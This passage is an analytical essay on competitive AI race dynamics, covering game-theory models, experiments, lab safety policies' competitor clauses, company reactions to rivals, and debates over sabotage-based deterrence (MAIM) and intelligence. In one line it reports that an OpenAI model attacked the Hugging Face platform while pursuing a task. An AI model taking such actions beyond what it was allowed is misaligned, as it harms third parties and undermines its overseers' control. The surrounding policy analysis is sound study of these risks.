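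*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than AI can at full speed, and the risk of disaster begins when the leading AI gets ahead of safety research. The firms could agree to advance only as fast as safety research does, but rivals see a firm's latest model only when the firm deploys it.

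Suppose firms that do safety research develop AI at half of full speed, and six months pass before a new model becomes public. A firm that secretly races for those six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before its rival can react. A longer delay makes cheating more tempting because it allows a larger lead.

At intermediate levels of risk, restraint can last only if the delay is short. When the risk is lower, the firms race even if the delay is short, and when it is higher, restraint can last however long the delay is. The paper suggests that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access inside a developer, could shorten the delay by reporting progress before deployment. But at every length of delay there is also an equilibrium in which both firms race, so they might still race even if an evaluator made restraint possible.

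These results are consistent with the earlier ones. Learning that a rival's model is nearly as good as yours may tempt you to cut corners, while learning that the rival has stopped training its next model gives you a reason to stop too. The second is closer to knowing the rival's intentions, and it's harder to learn because customers can test only released models.

Another recent paper, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), models two countries choosing between racing and a moratorium. It also includes luck and the size of the winner's advantage, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to stop. In its main setting, racing is 85% safe. An official who thought racing was much safer than that, or defeat much worse than in the model, could reasonably reach a different conclusion.

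### What people do when they play

Formal models assume that players calculate well, so experiments with real people are useful. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 people online to play a two-player race for money. In each round, a safe move took a player forward one step, while an unsafe move took them forward one and a half and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

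The player who was ahead at the end won a large prize but could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe moves the player had made, up to a maximum that the experimenters set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

Neither of the experimenters' preregistered predictions came true. People played no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate test of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

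Later, exploratory analysis found that players were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had made one. When a player had just played safely and the race was level, the odds of playing unsafely were almost twice as high if the opponent had made an unsafe move. Players who were behind also took more risks, but this result was less robust. It was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113).

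The rules may partly explain why players who fell behind were reckless. Only winners and players who tied could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could make unsafe moves without risking one. In a real AI race, a competitor that was behind would also suffer if it caused an accident.

Everyone in the experiment could see both players' moves and progress, so the results can't show whether hiding that information would have made the players safer. The results do suggest that seeing a rival act recklessly can make a player more reckless, and that seeing a rival play safely may encourage restraint.

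Researchers have also had AI models play this game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) found that models could recall the rules well but still lose track of the race, and that rewording the same game could change their moves. Simulations with these models are therefore a poor substitute for experiments with people.

War games offer richer but much less controlled evidence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading technology companies. Espionage and deception were widespread, and many teams promised restraint in public while pursuing secret research. When all research was public, the companies almost always began to race.

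In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Race models leave this possibility out if they let the laggard choose only how careful to be. A company that learns a rival is far ahead may relax, but a state with cyber weapons or an army could attack instead.

Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn, so finishing slightly behind did not always mean losing. In the few games where players agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, someone often broke the agreement. The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on strong ways to check compliance.

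The evidence for these patterns is weak. They come from the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the paper, and only 17 of the 43 games had a completed record form. The rules gave teams secret actions and cyber powers, so players' use of them is unsurprising. Many players also worked in AI or were training to do so, and some sessions took place at conferences for people already worried about AI. The games are therefore more useful for identifying ways a race could go wrong than for estimating how often it would.

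### Is today's race close and decisive?

The best open-weight Chinese model is three months behind the best public American ones. Whether that gap counts as close depends on how much time a developer could save by dropping its precautions. If precautions add only a few weeks, the laggard can't overtake by cutting them, and the leader can be careful without losing its lead. If they add six months, a laggard that cuts them could overtake a leader that doesn't. Some leading American labs may be closer to each other than to their Chinese competitors, so the pressure to cut corners could be stronger among American labs than between the two countries.

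Decisiveness is harder to judge, partly because people often confuse it with the value of the prize. In the models, decisiveness is the chance that whoever is slightly ahead will finish first, and a race for an enormous prize can still depend on luck. Someone who says the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage is talking about how bad it would be to lose, which is called enmity in the models.

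In the commercial race, losing is usually bearable, because several companies can sell good models at the same time and customers can switch from one year to the next. That keeps enmity low in the model's sense, though a company that needs constant investment may find losing harder to bear. Enmity is probably much higher between governments that expect superintelligence to determine which of them dominates the other.

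Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging how decisive a race is by how confident researchers are about the steps that remain. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast how long the remaining work would take. The race had become more decisive, and American scientists had stopped publishing important results.

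In 2023 the same paper described AI as a technology at an early and uncertain stage, citing experts who thought human-level systems were decades away. That judgement now looks out of date. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 the head of Anthropic called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of other leading American companies soon supported the idea.

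Decisiveness has probably risen since 2023, and it would rise further if AI systems took over more of the research, because a small lead could then grow quickly. But DeepSeek's R1 showed that a company many people had underestimated could still close much of the gap with cheaper methods. Nobody has measured m for the AI race, so claiming that it is above or below 6 would be rash. The threshold also depends on assumptions about skill and enmity.

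This uncertainty makes it risky to base a disclosure policy on capability alone. Publishing detailed test scores may ease a race while luck still matters but intensify it near the end. A developer could stop publishing then, but its sudden silence might alarm competitors more than the scores would have. Evidence that a rival is keeping its precautions, or has paused a training run, is less likely to backfire. A government or company with limited ability to gather intelligence would do better to look for this evidence than to estimate more exactly who is ahead.

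## How do AI companies change course when a rival moves ahead?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have provisions about competitors in their safety policies. Each policy lists the dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. The companies write the policies themselves and can revise them.

### The competitor clauses

OpenAI writes in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI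 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company is rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

The clause applies only after a rival releases a model, so OpenAI can run its own tests on that model. Tests can show whether the model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, but not whether the rival's staff review suspicious accounts. OpenAI could therefore conclude that the rival's safeguards are weaker than they are.

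Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no single clause of this kind. Google writes that adopting certain precautions would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". When it decides whether a model that could help with weapons or cyberattacks is safe enough to release, it may consider what other public models can already do. Google reasons that if those models are just as capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk.

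Semafor reports that Anthropic's old policy was to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless the company could be certain the model would be safe. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

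Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

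| Developer | What it has to know about rivals | Who decides | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Whether a released model is high-risk and poorly safeguarded | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | OpenAI promises to acknowledge any adjustment |
| Google DeepMind | What other public models can do and how well their developers protect them | An internal governance body that the policy does not name | No promise to announce the comparison, though Google aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |
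| Anthropic | What rivals have built or will soon build, and how safe it is | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy; also the board and a separate trust if the comparison plays a major role | A published comparison with rivals, possibly with redactions |

Anthropic needs the intelligence that is hardest to get, because its promises depend on models that rivals haven't released and may not have finished. The company acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

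Uncertainty about a rival has opposite effects under the OpenAI and Anthropic policies. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has changed the risks before it relaxes any safeguards, so they stay in place if it can't find out. Anthropic's promise to delay takes effect only if it has strong evidence, and without that it is free to continue. One secretive competitor could be enough to keep both provisions from ever applying. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that isn't a commitment rivals can rely on.

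### Should one company's safeguards depend on another's?

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that one developer's restraint achieves little if the others continue. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic gave up the promise because of what it expected its rivals to do, though it writes in the policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while others race on without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen".

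The argument for loosening safeguards when a rival's are weaker is strongest for deliberate misuse. If anyone can download an unguarded model that explains how to make a nerve agent, strict safeguards on a similar model won't stop many attackers. The argument is much weaker for accidents, since a rival's carelessness doesn't make your own model less likely to escape your control. Google's policy partly reflects this difference. It lists other public models as a consideration when judging misuse, but not when judging whether safeguards are good enough for a model that greatly speeds up AI research.

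Reasoning about added risk can also mislead when every developer does it. Suppose five developers each release a model with an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster. Each can truthfully say that the other four already impose a risk of about 8% and that its own model adds less than two percentage points. The total is still 9.6%, and this reasoning gives none of the five a reason to reduce it.

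Developers can also cite one another to justify weaker safeguards. If the least careful company tests for one week, a company that used to test for eight might cut back to three and still be more protective, and a third company could then cite both. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival it cites would keep any company that adopted it above the level of the least careful developer, but they could all end up just above it.

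A company could change course because of a false belief about a rival. An American company might hear that a rival has cancelled its biological tests, cut its own tests in response, and learn a month later that the rival had only moved its testing to an outside contractor. OpenAI has promised to acknowledge an adjustment, which would at least give the rival a chance to correct the record.

Critics doubt that the policies constrain much. Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, was among those who objected to OpenAI's clause when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) reaches the conclusion in its title by analysing which actions the framework requires and which it only allows. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible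 Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now relies on arguments that only have to seem reasonable to Anthropic, though he credits the company for saying so openly.

Competition can push standards up as well. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and costs no more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. This is an anecdote from someone with a stake in it, but it is plausible because AI companies compete hard for researchers. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that leads in order to set an example also gives its rivals a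 reason to race.

### What companies have done

The best-documented reaction to a rival is an internal alarm. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's managers had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released three weeks earlier. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a search engine built on OpenAI's technology. Bloomberg later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the head of Google's AI ethics reviews had overruled her team's finding that Bard wasn't ready. She said she had added to the team's list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who decided to go ahead with a limited launch.

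OpenAI had its own code red three years later, in December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3. Sam Altman told staff in a memo to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects, including advertising. GPT-5.2 came out ten days later. The Verge reported that OpenAI had brought the launch forward, while an OpenAI executive said that the code red had helped but was not the reason for the date. These accounts do not establish that OpenAI cut its safety tests.

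Altman has also said that a competitor changed his plans. In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, he wrote that "we will pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini within days, but Altman had said before R1 came out that o3-mini was a couple of weeks away, so its timing is weak evidence that DeepSeek sped up OpenAI's releases.

Most of the evidence about shortened testing comes from staff. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post, citing people familiar with the work, reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into one week. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people, reported that OpenAI's testers were now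 given days instead of the months they once had. OpenAI said it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in 2023.

These reports support Brundage's account of shrinking test periods, though he attributes only part of the change to competition. Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI safety team, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He could judge the company's priorities firsthand, but he didn't blame any particular competitor.

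Most of these episodes took place before OpenAI published its competitor clause. A company under pressure can move a launch date without changing its safety policy, and outsiders are much less likely to notice this than a policy change.

In 2026 the two companies also slowed down for internal reasons. OpenAI paused work on a model called Astra in August, after one of its models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI also put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Its *People must remain in control of the future* says this came "at a real competitive cost".

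Anthropic announced delays of its own on 30 November, as the heads of several labs called for a joint slowdown. It put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Amodei, the company's CEO, recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. Anthropic said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that it had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

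These pauses are evidence against the claim that a company can't realistically stop alone. Anthropic paused nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause. But a delay of weeks sets a company back far less than the open-ended halt that Anthropic's old policy could have required, and nobody yet knows whether its competitors will use the time to get ahead. Anthropic plans to publish a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

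### Responding to a dangerous plan

Suppose a company hears from a trusted source that a rival is about to let an unreleased model run its research with almost no human supervision. The company might speed up its own work, or decide that its precautions no longer matter much. It could also warn the rival, tell a government, publish what it knows, or offer to hold back if the rival does.

A private warning is most believable when the rival can check it and it asks for nothing that would help the sender. For example, a company could send a test showing that the rival's monitoring misses a certain kind of behaviour. Advice to delay a launch is less believable, even if it is good advice, because the delay would help the sender. A warning is useful mainly when the rival has overlooked a danger. If its managers know the risk and have accepted it, they mostly learn from the warning that they have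 a leak.

Governments can do things a competitor can't, such as demand documents, but only if they have the legal power and staff who can understand what they receive. They will also discount a complaint from a company that would profit from the rival's trouble, unless it comes with evidence. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek fines from those that don't. A plan that breaks the rival's own framework would therefore be worth reporting, though there may be no breach if the framework lets the rival relax its safeguards when others do. The law also lets the public report serious AI incidents, but this doesn't cover a plan that hasn't yet led to one. If the rival is in China, an American agency can raise the matter with the Chinese government but can't order the company to stop.

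Publishing a report about a rival works well when it describes flaws in a released model, because anyone can repeat the test. It works badly for plans, because the rival can deny the report or change the plan, and readers can't tell which has happened. Other developers may also learn from the report that the risky method is worth trying, or may conclude that they are behind. A company is more credible when it publishes facts about itself, as OpenAI did in November 2026. It released its record of how well successive models predict text, which it considers commercially sensitive, hoping to establish a shared measure of progress.

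An offer of mutual restraint is most credible from a company that is ahead and has already begun to hold back, because it has something to lose. A company that is behind would appear to be asking for time to catch up. Either way, each side must be able to check whether the other has kept its word. OpenAI says that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, so it would have trouble telling whether a rival had sincerely accepted such an offer.

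In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. The commitment doesn't apply to a reckless rival, and even with a careful one, OpenAI would have to judge the rival's values, which are among the hardest things to learn from outside.

Competition law complicates any such bargain. Companies that agree to delay their products can look like a cartel, whatever their motives. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* notes that it is unclear whether enforcers would let AI developers coordinate their pace. A company that announces its own pause and invites others to follow takes less legal risk than one that privately negotiates dates with a competitor.

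## Can intelligence on a rival's AI project support deterrence?

A government that learns of a dangerous AI project abroad can threaten to sabotage it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a strategy around this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower dared to launch its nuclear weapons because the other could still destroy it in return.

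### How the threat would work

Suppose the United States and China both believe that whoever controls the first superintelligence could dominate the other. MAIM would then work like this:

1. Each state watches the other's AI projects.
2. One of them detects a bid for dominance, meaning an attempt to build a superintelligence that only its rival would control.
3. It threatens to sabotage the project. If the project continues, it starts with covert interference and moves up to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI.
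4. Each state expects this response, concludes that a bid would fail and doesn't make one.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to behave roughly like this without any agreement. They also want to make the stand-off more stable, for example through inspections and by building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Every step relies on intelligence. The watching state has to distinguish a bid from ordinary AI development early enough to act, and it has to know which sites the project depends on. Its rival has to believe that the watching state would notice a bid.

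The rival also has to believe that holding back would make it safer. Suppose the watcher would attack 80% of real bids and, by mistake, 20% of ordinary projects. Holding back then cuts the rival's risk of attack from 80% to 20%. If poor intelligence led the watcher to attack ordinary projects just as often as real bids, holding back would not reduce the rival's risk, so the threat would not deter it.

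MAD required much less intelligence about a rival than MAIM does. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that a nuclear attack is a clear red line. The victim can hardly miss it and responds afterwards, whereas under MAIM a state has to act before its rival finishes its AI project. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM depends on the threat of striking first.

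### Why a bid would be hard to see

Jason Ross Arnold makes the fullest case that intelligence can't support deterrence in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He first argues that counting chips and data centres would miss a new algorithm or a way of learning from less data, either of which could matter as much as hardware. DeepSeek's R1 surprised Washington partly for this reason.

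Progress may also come too quickly for leaders to act. In the fastest scenario that Arnold considers, AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence within days or even minutes. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that most projections allow months to years. But even months could be tight. If the process took six months, and an agency needed two to notice it and two more to confirm it, leaders would have two months left to decide on sabotage and carry it out.

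AI development is also spread across many places. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs developing frontier models, some with several sites, and others in Europe. Hendrycks and colleagues hope AI tools will help monitor dispersed projects in the far future. Arnold objects that such tools don't yet exist and might arrive too late.

The last difficulty he raises is that a lab can't tell whether a state is spying to get warning of a threat or to steal. The lab will tighten its security either way, and the watching state will then see less and worry more. Delaney concludes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that anyone who favours MAIM should not want labs to reach the highest level of security, because rivals need to be able to observe them. But weaker security would also make the labs easier to steal from.

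Rivals would also try to mislead each other. Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force to frighten the United States, but a leader who feared sabotage would want his country's AI project to look less advanced than it was.

These difficulties can cause false positives and false negatives. A false positive is a warning about a bid that isn't happening. In Arnold's example, American officials prepare to sabotage what is really a Chinese cloud service. A false negative is a failure to notice a real bid, perhaps because it uses a new kind of model that spies don't know about.

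### How often would a warning be right?

Even a fairly good warning sign can produce mostly false positives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts study 1,000 large build-ups of computing power, of which 50 are bids for dominance and 950 are harmless. The analysts look for a sign, such as a lab that suddenly stops publishing research, which appears in 80% of bids and 20% of harmless build-ups.

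The sign will appear in 40 bids and 190 harmless build-ups, so only 40 of the 230 warnings (17%) are right. The sign raises the probability of a bid from 5% to 17%, but harmless build-ups are so much more common than bids that they still account for most of the warnings. The analysts also miss 10 of the 50 bids.

More generally, let p be the share of build-ups that are bids (the prior), h the share of bids that show the sign, and f the share of harmless build-ups that show it. The probability that a warning is right is then ph / (ph + (1 − p)f). The table shows how this probability changes with the prior and the quality of the sign.

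| The sign appears in | Prior 1% | Prior 5% | Prior 20% | Prior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of bids, 20% of the rest | 4% | 17% | 50% | 80% |
| 95% of bids, 20% of the rest | 5% | 20% | 54% | 83% |
| 80% of bids, 5% of the rest | 14% | 46% | 80% | 94% |
| 95% of bids, 1% of the rest | 49% | 83% | 96% | 99% |

If the prior probability of a bid is 5%, cutting the false alarm rate from 20% to 5% makes warnings much more reliable, while raising the detection rate from 80% to 95% barely helps. An agency would therefore do better to look for signs that harmless projects almost never show than for signs that every bid shows.

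The prior matters just as much, and nobody can measure it, because there are no past bids for superintelligence to count. After seeing the first sign in the table, an official who thinks half of China's build-ups are bids will be 80% sure that this one is, while a colleague who puts the share at 1% will be only 4% sure. They can agree on every fact in the intelligence report and still disagree about what to do.

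Combining signs helps if they are independent. If a second, independent sign is as good as the first, a build-up that shows both has a 46% chance of being a bid. But only 64% of bids show both, so an agency that waits for the second sign will miss more than a third of them. Many signs also have a common cause. Any large data centre needs both chips and a power connection, so once an agency has seen one, seeing the other adds little evidence about the centre's purpose.

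A rival could also learn which sign the analysts rely on and hide it. If the first sign then appeared in only 40% of bids, a warning would be right about 10% of the time.

### When a doubtful warning might be enough

A government might still attack on a warning that is probably wrong. Suppose the warning has a 17% chance of being right, and an attack would stop a real bid for dominance half the time. The attack then has about a 9% chance of preventing the rival's dominance, so it makes sense only if leaders think that dominance would be more than 11 times as bad as the attack and its consequences. Leaders who believe a rival's dominance would end their state might think so, unless they expect the attack to start a nuclear war.

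A government could wait for better evidence, but its rival might finish first. Arnold describes how this fear could escalate. Each government expects to be attacked if its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence, so it decides to attack first. Each side then needs to know what the other believes about its progress, which is even harder to learn than how good the other's models are.

MAIM's gradual steps partly address this problem. Covert interference is less drastic than a missile strike, so weaker evidence can justify it, and it gives the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival can learn from early steps that it has crossed a line. But they also say that MAIM doesn't depend on the victim knowing who sabotaged it. If a lab mistakes sabotage for an ordinary fault, the sabotage may delay the project, but it can't warn the rival to back down.

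### Red lines and the power to stop a project

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest a red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI systems doing AI research entirely by themselves rather than helping human researchers. They think sabotage would clearly be justified if a state let a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without people.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) questions whether anyone could see a rival cross that line. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. David Abecassis, who wrote the essay, sets seven conditions for successful deterrence:

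- The rival can't get what it wants without crossing the red line.
- The deterring state can monitor the line.
- It can explain the line clearly.
- It is able to carry out its threat.
- It is willing to do so.
- The threatened harm outweighs what the rival would gain.
- The rival takes costs and benefits into account.

He thinks MAIM fails mainly because of its red line. AI systems take over research gradually, so a lab can approach full automation in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building AI, so analysts would have to detect an increase in something labs do every day. Even a lab's own staff often can't predict what their next model will be able to do.

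Abecassis also finds the argument circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would help a state to demand inspections. But a state can't convincingly threaten sabotage over a line if it can't tell when a rival has crossed it, and it may need inspections to tell. He would draw the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, and accept the loss of some of AI's benefits.

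An earlier line would work best if both states had agreed to it. Today a large data centre is weak evidence of a bid because so many companies build them for customers. If both governments had stopped all such building, a hidden data centre would be much stronger evidence, because harmless ones would be rare.

To deter a rival's AI project, a state must be able to stop it as well as detect it. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that either state could stop the other. As Mazarr summarises their argument, neither could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also find it hard to imagine intelligence good enough to justify a war, partly because no obvious threshold exists. The two sides would watch each other with near-paranoia, and the result could be "a hair-trigger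 balance of AI terror".

Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter. A state that halts its project to avoid sabotage loses roughly as much as it would if the project were sabotaged, so it may as well try. Abecassis reports that in war games about AI, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other covertly. This slowed both teams, but he hasn't seen a game in which sabotage, or even air strikes, stopped AI development altogether.

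Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. If states fear that a rival could soon dominate them, poor intelligence will tempt them to attack whether or not anyone has proposed MAIM. Rules about escalation and inspection would at least give them a more structured way to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja regard a bid for total dominance as the aggressive act and the threat to stop it as self-defence. They also think MAIM could be useful even if it failed to deter, because a determined rival would have to spend money protecting its project and would reveal its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings.

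They are probably right that rejecting MAIM wouldn't remove the temptation to attack, but their defence of vague red lines is weaker. They point out that no rival has shut down the American power grid, although the United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response. But a government would know at once if its power grid failed, whereas it might not learn that a rival had automated its research until it was too late to respond.

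Rendall and colleagues also compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that looks harmless. They think war would be more likely if a rival's AI were evidently improving itself very quickly, and note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis.

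Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%. These figures are one researcher's judgements, but they show how quickly the probability falls when several uncertain things all have to happen. He also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so China's leaders could receive accurate intelligence about an American project and still fail to see why it mattered.

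### The Manhattan Trap

Three months before MAIM appeared, Katzke and Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that an American race to superintelligence would defeat itself. They accept its supporters' assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. China can then steal the research and keep pace if it is able to spy on the American project, but may attack before the project is finished if it isn't.

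They see three possible exceptions. China might not grasp what is at stake, but then the United States would have no Chinese bid to race against. The United States might hide how close it was, but its construction, power use, supply chains and researchers would probably reveal it. Or China might expect to win, in which case the race would be so close that neither side would have time for safety.

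A choice between theft and attack is a slight oversimplification. China might steal a model but lack the chips to make full use of it, or its spies might learn that the United States was years from superintelligence. Delaney adds that a state expecting to catch up soon has little reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman's confidence that nobody could hide such a project seems to conflict with Arnold's doubts about observation. They could both be right, since a rival could see a giant data centre and still not know what it was for. That would be dangerous, because visible build-ups with unclear purposes produce false alarms. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to look different from civilian AI, at least while it needs the largest data centres, but companies also use huge data centres to serve customers.

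They think the two states can still escape the trap, because each would prefer mutual restraint to a race. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better on average by holding back if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, and imperfect intelligence could be enough to show that the chance is that high.

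The answer depends heavily on how much a state gains by racing alone. If the lone racer got 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be at least 50% confident that its rival would hold back before doing the same. If the lone racer got more than 10, a state would race no matter what it learned about its rival. Katzke and Futerman put the value low because they think the winner might provoke a war, lose control of its AI or hand dangerous power to the few people who ran it. Better intelligence about China wouldn't change the mind of an American official who dismissed all three risks.

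### Preparations and alternatives in 2026

Mazarr, writing in 2026, sees no sign that either the American or the Chinese government thinks in terms of MAIM. He writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, while most reports suggest Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

A Chinese analyst looking for an American bid for dominance could easily see one in Executive Order 14363, which President Trump signed in November 2025. The order launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in scientific research, and compared the country's AI effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026).

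Some Americans want their government to prepare to intervene against China's AI development. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written by former White House official Jacob Stokes for the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI. It also calls for better ways to track what goes into AGI and how close models are to important thresholds. Stokes has said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify intervening.

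According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he considers cyberattacks less likely to provoke large-scale retaliation and calls bombs and missiles the most dangerous option. But he warns that AGI may arrive gradually and out of sight. If so, an exercise that begins by telling players that China is about to build AGI would skip the hardest part, which is finding that out.

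In March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged another in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026). Iran later threatened a $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates but did not strike it. These attacks show that cheap drones can reach expensive buildings, but they are weak evidence of whether China or the United States would attack the other's home territory to stop an AI project.

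Mazarr's own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, is based on the view that superintelligence will arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so no single moment would justify a preventive war. The two governments would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also keep investing in AI, gather as much intelligence as it could and make its society harder to disrupt. Intelligence would still matter a great deal, but a false alarm might lead to extra spending on defence instead of an attack. Mazarr concedes that this stability could end if leaders expected a sudden leap in AI capability, even mistakenly.

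*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours making the American AI industry more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

A rival could mistake efforts to protect AI infrastructure for a sign of hostile plans. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and defend parts of its AI infrastructure so that no single attack could destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja would infer hostile plans if a rival protected its projects this way while refusing inspections and ignoring warnings. If an American company moved its chips underground for fear of Chinese missiles, Chinese analysts could therefore see the move as a warning sign.

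## When is it ethical to spy on a rival or to use leaked plans?

A government that wants early warning of a dangerous AI project abroad may have to deceive or bribe people, or persuade them to betray an employer. Philosophers who think this can be right think so only under certain conditions. A state that only wants to know what its rival is doing can meet these conditions more easily than a state that steals the technology or a company that spies on a competitor.

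### Arguments for and against spying

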